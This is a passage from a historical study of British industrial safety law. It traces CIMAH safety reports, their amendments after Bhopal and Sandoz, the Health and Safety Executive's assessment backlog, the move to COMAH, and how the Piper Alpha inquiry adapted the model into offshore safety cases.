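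The schedule was also vague about consequences. The operator had to estimate how many people on the site might be exposed to danger, but not how many outside it, even though the report had to describe the population nearby. A reader could roughly estimate the harm by combining that description with the information on accidents and weather, but the schedule did not require the operator to do so.

Schedule 6 also set no standard of proof. It did not specify how reliable a valve had to be, how much test data the operator needed, or how to treat uncertainty. Welsh, who worked for HSE, wrote that HSE had no specific criteria for accepting or rejecting a report, only guidance and its assessors' judgement. The nuclear inspectors, by comparison, had published dose limits and rules on barriers in 1979.

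The distributor also did not have to explain why it needed 240 tonnes of chlorine, although keeping half as much might have reduced the danger more than any valve could. The Health and Safety at Work Act still obliged it to do whatever was reasonably practicable, but Schedule 6 did not require it to set out the options it had rejected or their costs.

### The amendments after Bhopal and Sandoz

Britain made the original Regulations on 4 December 1984, the day after a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide factory at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Regulations set a one-tonne threshold for processing that chemical. In the February debate Prescott said only one British plant, at Grimsby on Humberside, used the same chemicals as Bhopal.

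The two main amendments to CIMAH were made in 1988, after Bhopal, and in 1990, after a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland. Wilkinson dated them to 1987 and 1988, which are the dates of the European directives.

The first of these, *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1988*, came into force on 21 September 1988. It mainly lowered thresholds. The processing threshold for the full duties fell from a tonne to 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, and from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms for phosgene, a very poisonous gas. For chlorine, the threshold fell from 200 tonnes to 75 for storage and from 50 to 25 for processing. The amendment also relaxed a few limits, including those for some cobalt and nickel powders.

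If the distributor had owned only one of its two compounds, with 120 tonnes of chlorine, its duty before September 1988 would have been to provide evidence under regulation 4. After that it would have needed a full report, but would have had until March 1992 to send it. It would also have had to prepare a site emergency plan by 21 December 1988.

The rules for warehouses needed a different kind of change. The original storage rules covered a short list of substances, but a warehouse might hold hundreds of other products, none in a large quantity. The Sandoz fire in November 1986 showed how much damage such a stock could do when firefighting water washed pesticides into the Rhine.

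In February 1985, Richard Caborn MP told the Commons about a fire the previous December in a Sheffield warehouse that held about 70 tonnes of chemicals. More than 400 firefighters attended and about 100 became ill. Asbestos from the building drifted five miles and closed 31 schools. The firefighters had no list of what was inside, and the city's chief fire officer and planners told Caborn that the new Regulations would not have applied to such a warehouse.

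*The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1990* came into force on 31 December 1990. They kept a longer list of named substances but also covered whole categories, such as toxic or highly flammable products, and operators had to add up the quantities of everything in a category. The full duties now applied to a store with 20 tonnes of products classed as very toxic, or 200 tonnes of toxic, oxidising or explosive ones. The Sheffield warehouse would probably still not have needed a report unless at least 20 of its 70 tonnes were very toxic, but 10 tonnes of toxic products would have been enough for regulation 4 to apply.

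A warehouse's stock changed from week to week, so its operator could hardly describe the purity of every product in advance. The 1990 Regulations required such details for mixed stores of this kind only so far as was appropriate.

The 1990 amendment also gave neighbours more information, and they no longer had to ask for it. The list of required information grew from three items to eleven, including the names of the substances, the possible effects on people and the environment, how the operator would warn people of an accident, and where they could find out more. The operator had to consult the local authority about this information but remained responsible for its accuracy. Neighbours still could not insist on seeing everything, because the operator could take its commercial interests into account when someone asked for more.

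### Argument and description

Regulation 7 required a report "containing the information specified in Schedule 6". David Crouch, a Conservative MP and director of a chemical company, told the Commons in 1985 that the regulation set out "the safety case" and required manufacturers to identify the dangers and confirm that they had provided appropriate controls. The requirement he described is closer to regulation 4.

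This helps explain why Cullen and Barrell described CIMAH reports so differently. Cullen described them as a demonstration, which fits regulation 4, while Barrell described something less demanding, which fits regulation 7 and Schedule 6 better.

Mansfield thought that a safety case should identify the hazards, assess their likelihood and severity, and demonstrate that the safeguards and emergency arrangements were adequate. Schedule 6 clearly required the operator to identify the hazards. It also required a description of the safeguards and emergency procedures, but did not require the operator to show that they were adequate. By contrast, a later British schedule, *Particulars to Be Included in a Safety Case*, repeatedly requires "particulars to demonstrate" that the operator's arrangements are adequate.

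The maps, quantities, staff names and weather records in a CIMAH report were plainly descriptive. The possible causes of an accident and the measures against them could form an argument if the operator connected them. The chlorine distributor could simply report that it had an automatic valve, or it could explain that the valve would limit the release from a burst hose to 300 kilograms, give the supporting test results, and say what would happen if the valve stuck. An inspector could check and dispute the fuller explanation, but Schedule 6 did not clearly require it.

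Welsh called HSE's assessment of a report "a test of the evidence not the activity". If the distributor had no automatic valve and said so, its report could still satisfy Schedule 6, even though the site might be breaking the 1974 Act. The inspector had to use regulation 4 to make the company show that its precautions were adequate.

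## How the regulator examined CIMAH reports and what it found

HSE examined the CIMAH safety reports, asked operators for missing information and used the reports to plan inspections. It did not approve the reports, so a plant could run for years before HSE finished assessing its report. HSE found only about a quarter of the first large batch entirely satisfactory. Many of the others left out the worst possible accidents.

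### From arrival to confirming letter

Staff from HSE's field operations and technology divisions had to work together to examine every report, as a minister explained in Hansard (1991). For the chlorine store in the earlier example, the local inspector might judge whether the account of training and supervision was believable, while an engineer considered the tanks and valves.

According to Welsh, the assessors used published guidance and HSE's internal guidelines to look for serious gaps in the reports. If they found any, HSE could ask for more information or require the operator to resubmit the report. Some gaps suggested that the site itself was breaking the 1974 Act, and inspectors could follow those up on a visit. In Welsh's view, a report that gave enough information but revealed poor precautions still served its purpose if HSE used it to decide what to inspect first.

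HSE then inspected selected parts of the site against the report and finally sent a confirmatory letter. According to a parliamentary question from the Labour MP Tony Lloyd, HSE used the letter to confirm that it had examined the report and completed these inspections, and that it would refer to the report in future ones. The letter did not certify that the plant was safe. Patrick Nicholls, a junior employment minister, told MPs in January 1990 that HSE "assesses but does not approve" the reports (Hansard, 1990).

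### The deadline of 8 July 1989

Existing top-tier sites had until 8 July 1989, a year and two days after Piper Alpha exploded, to submit a full report. The government had set this deadline in 1984, so it was not a response to the disaster. According to Hansard (1987), HSE knew of 276 top-tier sites by the end of March 1987, 210 with large inventories and 66 with small ones. It therefore had a fair idea of how much work was coming.

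HSE encouraged companies to spread out their submissions, but a substantial number sent their reports just before the deadline. Three weeks after it, Andrew Bennett MP asked how many companies HSE had taken to court for breaching regulation 7, and Nicholls replied that there were none. Bennett also asked which companies had not submitted a full report. Nicholls refused to name them, saying that HSE did not name companies that might be breaking the law unless it had served an enforcement notice with implications for public safety (both answers are in Hansard, 1989). People living near a site therefore had no easy way to find out whether its report was late.

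By August 1989, HSE had received 331 reports and had not finished assessing 191 of them. The backlog was concentrated in industrial areas, with 139 of the unfinished assessments at five of HSE's 20 area offices (Scotland East, Merseyside, South Yorkshire and Humberside, the North East, and Wales).

Nicholls said HSE had expected a short-term peak and was dealing with it from existing resources, but he could not say when it would finish. HSE aimed to have 640 factory inspectors by April 1990, slightly fewer than the 665 that Bob Cryer had counted ten years earlier. Many inspectors were inexperienced. In Scotland East, which had the largest backlog, trainees made up 31 per cent of factory inspectors below the principal grade. But inexperience cannot fully explain the backlog, because the Marches office had a higher proportion of trainees, 40 per cent, and only one unfinished report.

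### What the figures count

Ministers gave three sets of figures on HSE's progress, the last of them in Hansard (1993):

| Date | Reports | HSE's findings |
|---|---|---|
| August 1989 | 331 received | 191 not fully assessed |
| May 1991 | 325 examined | 86 entirely satisfied Schedule 6 |
| 30 September 1992 | 668 received since April 1985 | 207 sufficient, 109 insufficient, 352 still under assessment |

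The table's figures for HSE's backlog, 191 reports and then 352 three years later, cover different sets of reports, so they don't show that the original backlog nearly doubled. CIMAH required operators to update their reports within three years, so those submitted for the July 1989 deadline were due for renewal by July 1992. The 1988 and 1990 amendments had also brought in new sites. Ministers did not say how many of the 668 reports were updates, but many probably were.

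The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of sites, because one site could need several reports. According to Hansard (1992), companies had notified HSE of 289 top-tier sites by the end of 1991, fewer than half the number of reports HSE had received by nine months later. Beale (2001), in *Positive and Negative Experience with the New COMAH Regime*, says that the chemical company Ciba had to produce several CIMAH reports for different areas of its works at Bradford and Grimsby.

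HSE's pass rate is also hard to determine. By May 1991 it had found 26 per cent of the examined reports entirely satisfactory. By September 1992 it had judged 316 reports and found 66 per cent of them sufficient. Reports may have improved, but "sufficient and suitable information" also sounds like an easier standard than "entirely satisfying" the schedule. HSE may also have judged the easier reports first. Depending on how it judged the remaining 352, the final share judged sufficient could have been from 31 to 84 per cent.

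A plant could be safe even if its report was inadequate, because the operator might have left out a minor detail or described good precautions badly. Wilkinson knew of well-managed installations with poor safety cases, and of poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. HSE would not name the companies whose reports were inadequate, so outsiders could not compare its verdicts with the companies' accident records.

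### Complaints about the delay

In June 1992 Lloyd told the Commons that HSE had been "incredibly dilatory" in assessing the risk at top-tier sites. The minister, Patrick McLoughlin, replied that Lloyd was right to mention HSE's diligence, although Lloyd had criticised its slowness. Cryer complained that a grave shortage of qualified inspectors left many small factories without a visit for years, but McLoughlin was confident that there were enough inspectors.

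Lloyd's complaint was only partly fair. By May 1991 HSE had examined nearly as many reports as it had received by August 1989, a respectable pace for documents that needed several kinds of specialist. Getting the reports into a satisfactory state took longer. Almost two years after the deadline, 239 of the examined reports still did not entirely satisfy the schedule, and the plants continued to operate in the meantime.

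### Faults in the early reports

Unlike the totals, Welsh's account describes what HSE's assessors found wrong. A major failing was that operators left out large but unlikely accidents, calling them "non credible" without justification. Farmer had criticised nuclear engineers for the same habit in 1967. The omissions also left gaps in the information operators gave to emergency planners and neighbours.

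Operators often assumed that their safety systems would always work. The chlorine distributor, for instance, might never mention what would happen if its automatic valve stuck. Other common faults included:

- mistakes about how much of a substance was on the site and where it was
- mathematical models that the operator did not identify, or that did not suit the accident
- little attention to outside causes, such as an aircraft crash or an earthquake
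- no account of poisonous smoke and other substances that a fire might create
- little analysis of how one accident could set off another, or of harm to the environment.

Many companies had done much more analysis than they put in their reports. When HSE discussed the gaps with them, some turned out to have a lot of detailed information, including quantified risk assessments. These companies may have understood their hazards well, but HSE could not tell that from their reports.

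By 1998 most operators had reached their nine-year reviews, and Welsh thought most reports now dealt with these matters satisfactorily. But operators often did not use the reviews to consider what operating experience, newer models and changes to the plant implied for safety.

### What the 1999 Regulations changed

Britain replaced CIMAH with COMAH on 1 April 1999 to implement a second European directive. Negotiations over the first directive's faults had taken most of a decade. According to Williams (1992), in *Major Hazards*, Britain had pressed for a review because it thought the first directive was confusingly worded and some of its thresholds were wrong.

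The main change was that operators now had to make an argument. In *Charging into COMAH* (Scott, 2000), an HSE inspector explained that under the old rules it had been enough to describe the plant and its safety measures. Operators now also had to justify their choice of measures and explain how they would be effective. The chlorine distributor, for example, would have to explain what the automatic valve would do if the hose burst and show that the valve was reliable enough for the job. HSE did not expect proof beyond doubt. Britton said that to "demonstrate" meant to make the case.

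The other changes included:

| Subject | CIMAH | COMAH |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a report | One hazardous installation | The whole establishment |
| Regular update | Every three years | Every five years |
| Regulator | HSE | HSE jointly with an environment agency |
| Result of assessment | A confirmatory letter if the report was satisfactory | Written conclusions on every report |
| Seriously deficient precautions | HSE could use its general powers | The regulator had a duty to prohibit operation |
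| Public access | Neighbours received basic information | Anyone could read the report, apart from confidential parts |
| Cost of assessment | No charge under the Regulations | The operator paid, at first £102 an hour for HSE's time |

Unlike an offshore platform, an existing site could still operate without the regulator's acceptance of its report. Under the arrangements Britton described, a company building a new site needed the regulator's conclusions on one report before it began construction and on a second before it began operating. These conclusions were not formally a licence, but CIMAH had never required companies to wait for them. Britton said HSE had learned from both nuclear licensing and offshore safety cases when it designed the new procedures.

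COMAH also covered more sites. Around 120 establishments became top-tier for the first time, and the total rose to more than 350. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003) lists steelworks, explosives sites and whisky warehouses among the newcomers. The whisky warehouses were included even though an MP had asked in 1980 for an exemption for maturing Scotch.

Covering the whole site fixed a weakness in CIMAH. Beale wrote that at Ciba, CIMAH had applied to storage tanks of acrylamide, which could harm only the area close to the tank, but not to tanks of methyl chloride and trimethylamine, which could explode and cause significant damage hundreds of metres away. As a result, the company had often concentrated on the less dangerous tanks.

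### How operators and inspectors judged the change

Many operators disliked the new system. In *"Demonstration" Under COMAH*, Patterson and Berentzen (2001) wrote that relations with HSE had worsened, and blamed charging in particular. They described inspectors looking at their watches and announcing that the next part of a visit was chargeable. Patterson managed process safety at the chemical company Hickson & Welch and Berentzen worked for the industry's trade association, so they were speaking for the companies that were charged. But Scott, on the regulator's side, said inspectors had not generally welcomed charging either. The Health and Safety Commission had opposed it and left the decision to ministers.

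Operators also did not know when they had demonstrated enough, because there was no obvious point at which an assessor's reasonable questions would stop. Patterson and Berentzen imagined a pressure vessel in a phosgene plant. The operator has a maintenance system and satisfactory reports from outside inspectors, which most companies would consider adequate. An assessor might then ask how the vessel's design compared with the latest British Standard, who had reassessed it, and how the operator knew that this person was competent. Another might ask how hot the vessel could become if its temperature control failed, and how that figure was calculated.

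In March 2001 the regulators and the industry held a workshop to write four model demonstrations. They ran out of time to finish them and disagreed about how much detail was reasonable to require.

By 2000 people were saying that HSE had rejected 40 per cent of the first COMAH reports. Scott (2001), in *Moving Forward from Assessment to Inspection*, called the figure somewhat misleading because a few operators had submitted many volumes with the same faults. HSE and the environment agencies then wrote to all top-tier operators to explain the common problems. Even so, in early 2001 one group of inspectors covering Merseyside, Wales and parts of western England returned 13 of the 52 reports it received. Britton later put the national figure at up to 30 per cent.

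When a report suggested that important precautions were missing, inspectors visited early to check. Scott said they invariably found the plant substantially better than the report had indicated. The industry thought this showed that HSE was demanding too much paperwork, while Scott thought that companies were understating how good their plants were. He also accepted that the regulators had not always made clear what they wanted.

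### Whether writing reports made plants safer

There is little direct evidence of CIMAH's effect on safety, and most of it is testimony. *Evaluating the Impact of the COMAH Regime on Chemical Manufacturing Sites* (Beale, 2004) lists complying with CIMAH among the reasons for risk-reduction projects at Ciba before COMAH, alongside internal audits and discussions with insurers. So CIMAH prompted some improvements there, but Beale does not say how many, and he considered the overall result fragmented.

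Accident figures are inconclusive. According to Hansard (1992), HSE investigated every major accident at a CIMAH site and sent a report to the European Commission. But such accidents are rare, so a few more or fewer in a year may be chance. Williams also mentioned a belief that major accidents were under-reported on a large scale in the Directive's first ten years.

COMAH offered a better opportunity for a study because so many sites were writing their first safety report. *COMAH Safety Report Regime* (Thomas, 2003) described HSE's plan to compare these sites with those that had already been top-tier and with lower-tier sites that did not have to write a report. HSE hired the consultancy Entec to question operators so that they could criticise the system anonymously.

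The consultants sent questionnaires to 303 establishments, and half replied, including 66 per cent of the newcomers. According to HSE's *Safety report regime*, 90 per cent of respondents had changed their arrangements for major hazards because of COMAH, and 55 per cent said the changes would otherwise not have happened or would have taken much longer. These are operators' opinions about their own sites, and the half that did not reply may have had different ones. The changes also did not necessarily improve safety. The study found that writing a report could delay changes to how a site managed safety, and that whether COMAH was worth its cost was "finely balanced".

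Wilkinson also said there was emerging evidence that some operators, while preparing their COMAH reports, had found they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances. They found this before HSE had examined the reports, which supports his view that writing a report is worth more than the report itself. A smaller stock is hard to fake, but he did not say how many operators had reduced theirs.

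Beale published the rates at which Ciba's two sites spilled dangerous substances from 1997 to 2003. At Bradford the rate peaked in 1999, as COMAH was coming in, fell until 2001 and then rose again. The rate at Grimsby showed no clear pattern. Redundancies, new technology and the state of the business could all have affected the figures, and Beale concluded that he had not established a link with COMAH.

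He was more certain of the cost, which he estimated at £1.5 million over five years for the two sites. The same money could have bought about 800 new interlocks, devices that stop equipment from operating in an unsafe way. But the company had also turned the weaknesses it identified in its COMAH report into an improvement plan, which included new interlocks and fire protection. At Hickson & Welch, writing the report took about half of the safety, health and environment department's effort in 2000, and Patterson and Berentzen thought the benefits did not justify the time. They added that regulators who served formal notices about inadequate reports were generally asking for changes to the report, not the plant.

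Ciba's assessment at Bradford missed a simple fault, although it led to a project costing millions of pounds to reduce stocks and improve equipment on the high-risk plant. The site still had a chemical release because the team studying one of the lesser hazards had relied largely on procedures to control it. Beale thought that lowering a pump's maximum pressure or moving a sight glass could have prevented the release quite cheaply.

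Scott thought that assessing a safety report probably would not have prevented two accidents at top-tier sites. In one, two welders were burned while repairing a gas leak. The company had a detailed, computerised maintenance system that would have looked good in a report, but staff had not maintained the valve meant to isolate the pipe, and it would not close.

In the other case, 20 tonnes of concentrated hydrochloric acid escaped from a tank after acid ate through the bolts on a flange. The company's records showed that it had inspected the tank more often than its own schedule required. But its written inspection procedure did not include the flanges, and a recent repainting had covered the corrosion. Scott argued that inspection would prevent more accidents than assessment, though he accepted that two cases could not prove this. He thought an inspector visiting the tank would probably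 have noticed the damage, while one reading the report would have had no reason to suspect it.

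## What the Piper Alpha inquiry took from the onshore rules and what it changed

In November 1990 Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case. He took the idea from regulation 7 of the CIMAH Regulations but made the duty stricter, chiefly by requiring the regulator to accept the case before a new platform could start work. Nuclear stations had been subject to a comparable control since 1960. Neither arrangement had applied to offshore operators, because Parliament had given them a separate law.

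### Offshore safety law before 1988

The drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea in 1965, and the inquiry into its loss led to the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. The Act created the post of offshore installation manager, who coordinated safety on board and had powers like those of a ship's master, as Barrell explained. Later regulations covered operational safety, emergency procedures, and the construction and survey of platforms. Parliament passed the Act three years before Flixborough, so the offshore system took shape before the ACMH developed its ideas about operators studying their own hazards.

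A 1977 order extended the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act to offshore installations. Operators therefore had to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable, but they did not have to explain in writing how they had done so on each platform. CIMAH closed much of that gap on land in 1984, but it did not apply at sea. Mansfield pointed out that a platform might handle much the same hydrocarbons as a coastal gas terminal, at similar or even higher pressures. Yet only the terminal, if it held enough gas, had to send HSE a safety report.

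HSE was not the main offshore regulator. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* lists four bodies responsible for offshore safety: the Department of Energy, the Department of Transport, the Civil Aviation Authority and the certification authorities. An independent committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed the arrangements in 1980. Most of its members thought, on balance, that safety should stay with the Department of Energy, and the government agreed, according to Hansard (1990).

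Frank Dobson, speaking for Labour, told the Commons that the Burgoyne committee had also wanted goal-setting rules and a single government agency. He asked the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, to confirm Cullen's conclusion that almost nothing had come of these proposals by 1988. The list of four regulators supports that conclusion, at least on the single agency. Wilkinson thought it unfortunate that the offshore industry had remained insulated from the development of safety cases elsewhere.

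Dobson also said that the Department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when Piper Alpha exploded. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. He was probably counting a wider group, and he was speaking more than two years after the disaster.

### The disaster

On the night of 6 July 1988, staff on Piper Alpha tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to Hansard (1990). Condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, leaked from a temporary fitting, turned to vapour and exploded. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Fire then ruptured high-pressure gas pipelines, which at first fed it several hundred kilograms of fuel a second, according to *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992). The disaster killed 165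 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* attributes 109 of the deaths to smoke inhalation. Most of the victims died in the accommodation block, and Cullen concluded that many of them might have lived if someone had told them to get out by whatever means they could.

Cullen found that poor communication and weak management control were underlying causes of the accident. Occidental, the operator, used a permit-to-work system, through which each shift should learn what maintenance is under way and what equipment it must not use. That system had failed in a fatal accident in 1987, and a court had fined the company. Dobson said Occidental had still not changed it.

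The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found several faults. In a passage Dobson read out, Cullen called such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Wakeham gave a milder but compatible account, saying Cullen thought the inspectors had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. More visits of the same kind might have found more faulty equipment without revealing that staff on one shift did not know what the previous shift had dismantled.

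### Why Cullen chose CIMAH as his model

The government set up the inquiry a week after the explosion, and it heard 260 witnesses over 13 months. Cullen's report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, has two volumes. The first part covers the accident, and the second covers the changes needed to make offshore work safer.

Some of the pressure for change came from the industry. The UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), which represented 36 companies, asked the inquiry for a single regulator. It also proposed that the authorities check operators' management methods as well as inspect their platforms. Cullen heard evidence on quantified risk assessment from companies, consultants, and the British and Norwegian regulators. The Norwegians had experience of regulating North Sea platforms, whereas HSE's experience of major hazards was mostly on land.

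Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, quotes Cullen's explanation of the purpose of a safety case. Cullen held that each company should examine its operations mainly "to assure itself that its operations are safe". Demonstrating this to the regulator came second, although the workforce and the public could legitimately expect it and it gave the regulator a sound basis for control. Cullen's view is close to the ACMH's idea of supervised self-regulation.

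In his 1996 lecture Cullen also explained why he had not simply recommended more detailed rules. Such rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date, cannot cover every situation, and may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. He therefore wanted the main offshore regulations to set objectives, with a smaller number of rules on particular equipment. The government had already made one such rule after the disaster, which required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to platforms and gave operators no choice of method.

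Cullen treated regulation 7 of CIMAH as requiring a demonstration, although its text mainly required information. The model he took from it was therefore somewhat stronger than the regulation itself. It was also fairly untested, because HSE was still assessing the first large batch of CIMAH reports during his inquiry.

The influence of nuclear licensing is harder to establish, because neither Cullen's lecture nor Barrell's paper cites it as a source for the offshore scheme. But both the nuclear and offshore schemes made it unlawful to operate until a regulator had examined the operator's safety argument and was satisfied with it.

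### The two sets of rules compared

The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. They differed from CIMAH in these respects:

| Subject | CIMAH safety report | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's decision | The operator submitted the report and did not need approval | HSE had to accept the case |
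| People protected | Workers, neighbours and the environment | Mainly workers on the installation |
| Safety management | Describe the arrangements | Show that they were adequate and that someone audited them |
| Quantified risk assessment | Not required | Required for the refuge and encouraged elsewhere |
| Temporary refuge | Not required | A central part of the case |
| Updating | Every three years, and before an important change | Continuing review, with separate cases for stages such as design, operation and abandonment |
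| Departing from the document | Not an offence in itself | A crime, with two defences |

### Acceptance instead of submission

Cullen said he recommended acceptance because of the particular hazards offshore. Barrell explained that platform workers are isolated, that a small fire can spread quickly, and that acceptance gives offshore workers more assurance than CIMAH gave onshore workers.

Some companies objected to going further than CIMAH. Barrell thought they had misunderstood Cullen, who had explicitly recommended acceptance. He also argued that, since the new rules required an operator to demonstrate that its precautions were adequate, it would make little sense for HSE to read the demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on the earlier decision to require a demonstration.

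The ACMH had argued against licensing chemical works partly because approval tends to shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator. The draft offshore regulations tried to prevent this by defining acceptance of a safety case narrowly, as HSE notifying the operator that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". According to Pape, who headed HSE's offshore safety analysis branch, this did not reduce the operator's responsibility for the installation. HSE was judging the argument, although it might visit the platform to check it. But no legal definition can entirely prevent managers from relying on the regulator's approval.

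Acceptance also required a larger regulator. The government planned to increase the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. Barrell's division began in April 1991 with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. A backlog like that of the CIMAH reports could have stopped offshore oil production, which gave ministers a strong reason to pay for enough assessors.

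Existing platforms could keep operating while HSE read their cases. Wendes, who worked on BP's safety cases, expected the company to submit the last of them in November 1993 and HSE to accept them by November 1995. For those two years, the platforms would be in much the same position as an existing chemical site under CIMAH, except that after a set date it would be illegal to operate without an accepted case.

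### Workers in place of neighbours

A chemical works may have thousands of people living nearby, so CIMAH required off-site emergency plans and information for neighbours. A platform has no such neighbours, but its workers sleep on it. Mansfield estimated that they were exposed to its dangers for about 4,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for a worker on land. He described an installation as a hotel, heliport, dock, refinery, power station and drilling unit on an island often smaller than a football field.

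Pape explained that the offshore regulations defined a major accident mostly by injury to people, while the onshore CIMAH regulations defined it by a release of a substance or energy. The offshore definition included a fire or explosion that killed or seriously injured someone, major structural damage, and a helicopter collision. It also covered any other work accident that killed or seriously injured at least five people, such as a crane dropping its load on a group of workers, which CIMAH would not have treated as a major accident.

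However, the offshore safety case was less strict about harm to the environment. CIMAH covered it, whereas the offshore rules dealt mainly with the workforce. Mansfield thought nobody had properly determined the environmental effects of offshore work and that the industry could not ignore them. He mentioned toxic drilling fluids and spills that might reach the coast or fish spawning grounds.

### The temporary refuge

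On a chemical site, people can usually escape a fire by moving away from it. On Piper Alpha, workers gathered in the accommodation block, which did not keep out the smoke. Cullen therefore recommended a temporary safe refuge, where people could shelter while they decided whether to fight the fire, wait or leave. Pape believed that some of those who died might have survived if they had known how long the block would protect them and if there had been a protected way out.

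A refuge must be strong and have instruments to show how the fire is developing, communications equipment, and protected routes to the helicopter deck and lifeboats. About a third of Cullen's recommendations dealt with evacuation, escape and rescue.

Cullen wanted operators to start on this before the new regulations were ready. He asked for four immediate studies, covering fire risk, the vulnerability of emergency systems, how smoke and gas could enter the accommodation, and the means of evacuation and rescue. BP had around eight months to complete the evacuation studies for 25 installations. It could not finish the fire studies first, although their results would logically have fed into the others, and it relied mainly on engineering judgement to find any critical weaknesses.

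Many companies thought HSE's draft rules on refuges suited a large platform like Piper Alpha better than a small one with few people on board. Barrell accepted that the right refuge would depend on the installation, but he would not leave everything to negotiation. Cullen had wanted tough minimum standards because he expected them to be one of the main pressures for improvement.

### Putting numbers on the risk

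CIMAH did not require quantified risk assessment, but Cullen thought it was worth the effort offshore. Pape summarised Cullen's reasons: many people lived and worked on platforms, the risks were relatively high, platforms differed less from one another than hazardous sites on land did, and the disaster had shown that the dangers were real.

Lord Cullen was specific only about the refuge. The operator had to show by calculation that the refuge, escape routes and lifeboats would meet the required standard. For the rest of the platform, HSE's draft guidance suggested using quantified risk assessment wherever it was reasonably practicable. It might be better to rely on proven engineering standards in some areas, or to estimate only the likelihood of one event.

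HSE's initial benchmark was that conditions inside the refuge should become deadly within the first hour of an accident no more than once in 1,000 years. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a serious fire sends smoke towards the refuge once in 200 years, and that the dampers on its air intakes fail to close in one such fire out of 20. Smoke would fill the refuge about once in 4,000 years (0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025 a year). Suppose also that an explosion too powerful for the refuge's design occurs once in 2,000 years (0.0005 a year). The total is 0.00075 a year, or about once in 1,300 years, so the refuge would meet the benchmark.

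The operator would still have to consider better dampers, because the basic test was whether it had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The benchmark was also not especially strict. A worker who spent half the year on a platform that only just met it would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of being there when the refuge failed. HSE's 1988 paper had put the limit of tolerable risk for a worker at about 1 in 1,000 a year, so this danger alone could account for half of that limit if nobody in the refuge survived.

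BP had some reservations about these calculations. Wendes thought HSE's general advice on them was good, but that its specific criteria left companies little choice but to do a full assessment. He warned that the results can look "very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative" while readers lose sight of the assumptions behind them. He thought the calculations were more useful for comparing possible improvements than for deciding whether a risk was tolerable. Critchley had made a similar objection to nuclear risk figures in 1984. Barrell replied that calculation should support engineering judgement and never replace it.

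### Management and audit

CIMAH required onshore operators to describe how they managed safety, whereas offshore operators had to show that their management systems were adequate to ensure that they complied with safety law. Cullen's reason came from Piper Alpha, where Occidental had a permit-to-work system that staff did not use properly. When he presented the report, Wakeham said it was essential to have reliable assurance that companies consistently followed good principles of safety management as well as adopting them.

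The operator therefore had to audit its own system, and HSE would review the audits. Barrell called this a unique feature of the regulations. The auditors had to be independent of the managers responsible for the work and were expected to question the company's standards as well as check whether people met them. An audit might compare a sample of permits with the equipment that fitters had actually taken apart.

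Contractors were a particular concern because they employed many of the people who operated platforms, drilled wells and did repairs, and they had their own safety systems. Mansfield said these systems had to be compatible, especially when construction or drilling took place during production. The 1992 Regulations required a separate safety case for combined operations, such as two installations working together.

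Cullen also wanted workers to have a larger part in safety. The case for this is partly practical, because the people who use a procedure are usually the first to know that it does not work. Operators had to consult workers on important parts of the safety case, normally through the platform's safety committee. A separate Act of 1992 protected safety representatives from dismissal for carrying out that role.

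### Keeping the case up to date and obeying it

Mansfield thought the offshore proposals were more explicit than CIMAH about keeping the case up to date throughout an installation's life. The difference was smaller than he implied, because CIMAH also required regular updates. The offshore rules were closer to nuclear practice in requiring separate cases for the design, operation and abandonment of a fixed platform. Barrell explained that the timing let HSE and the operator discuss a proposal before the operator made irreversible decisions.

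Once HSE had accepted a safety case, regulation 10 of *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required the operator to ensure that people followed the health and safety procedures described in it. An operator that failed to do so committed a crime. Under this rule, if Occidental had described its permit-to-work system in an accepted case, it could have been prosecuted when staff ignored the system, even if no one had been hurt.

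The regulation allows two defences, which the operator must prove. The first is that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of safety in the circumstances, for example if a written evacuation route led into a fire, and that there was too little time to revise the case. The second is that someone else caused the breach by failing to co-operate as the Regulations required, and that the operator had taken all reasonable precautions.

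Offshore operators wrote their own rules and were then legally bound to follow them, an approach Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". Breaching a nuclear licence condition was also a crime, but the regulator chose the conditions. A cautious offshore company might describe its procedures vaguely to make them harder to break, though HSE could refuse to accept a vague safety case.

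### Mansfield's comparison

Mansfield worked for the Safety and Reliability Directorate, which had done the technical work for the Canvey Island study. He thought safety cases on land and at sea had the same basic aims and methods. But a platform's compact layout required a more detailed analysis, and the industry had less of the information needed to do it.

Researchers on land had mostly studied how fires, explosions and gas clouds affected people at a distance, because the public lived there. Everyone on a platform is close to the danger, so an assessor needed to know how the first explosion would damage the nearest wall and whether the fire could then reach a gas pipe. Most research had also dealt with gases heavier than air, while platforms mainly handled methane, which is lighter than air and would spread unpredictably around the decks and equipment.

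Good figures for leaks were also scarce, so quantified risk assessment, one of the main additions to the CIMAH model, was weakest where the new rules relied on it most. Assessors would have to use records from onshore plants, supplemented by limited offshore experience, and Mansfield expected some of the estimated risks to be unrealistically high. The uncertainty might also make it hard to tell which kinds of leak mattered most.

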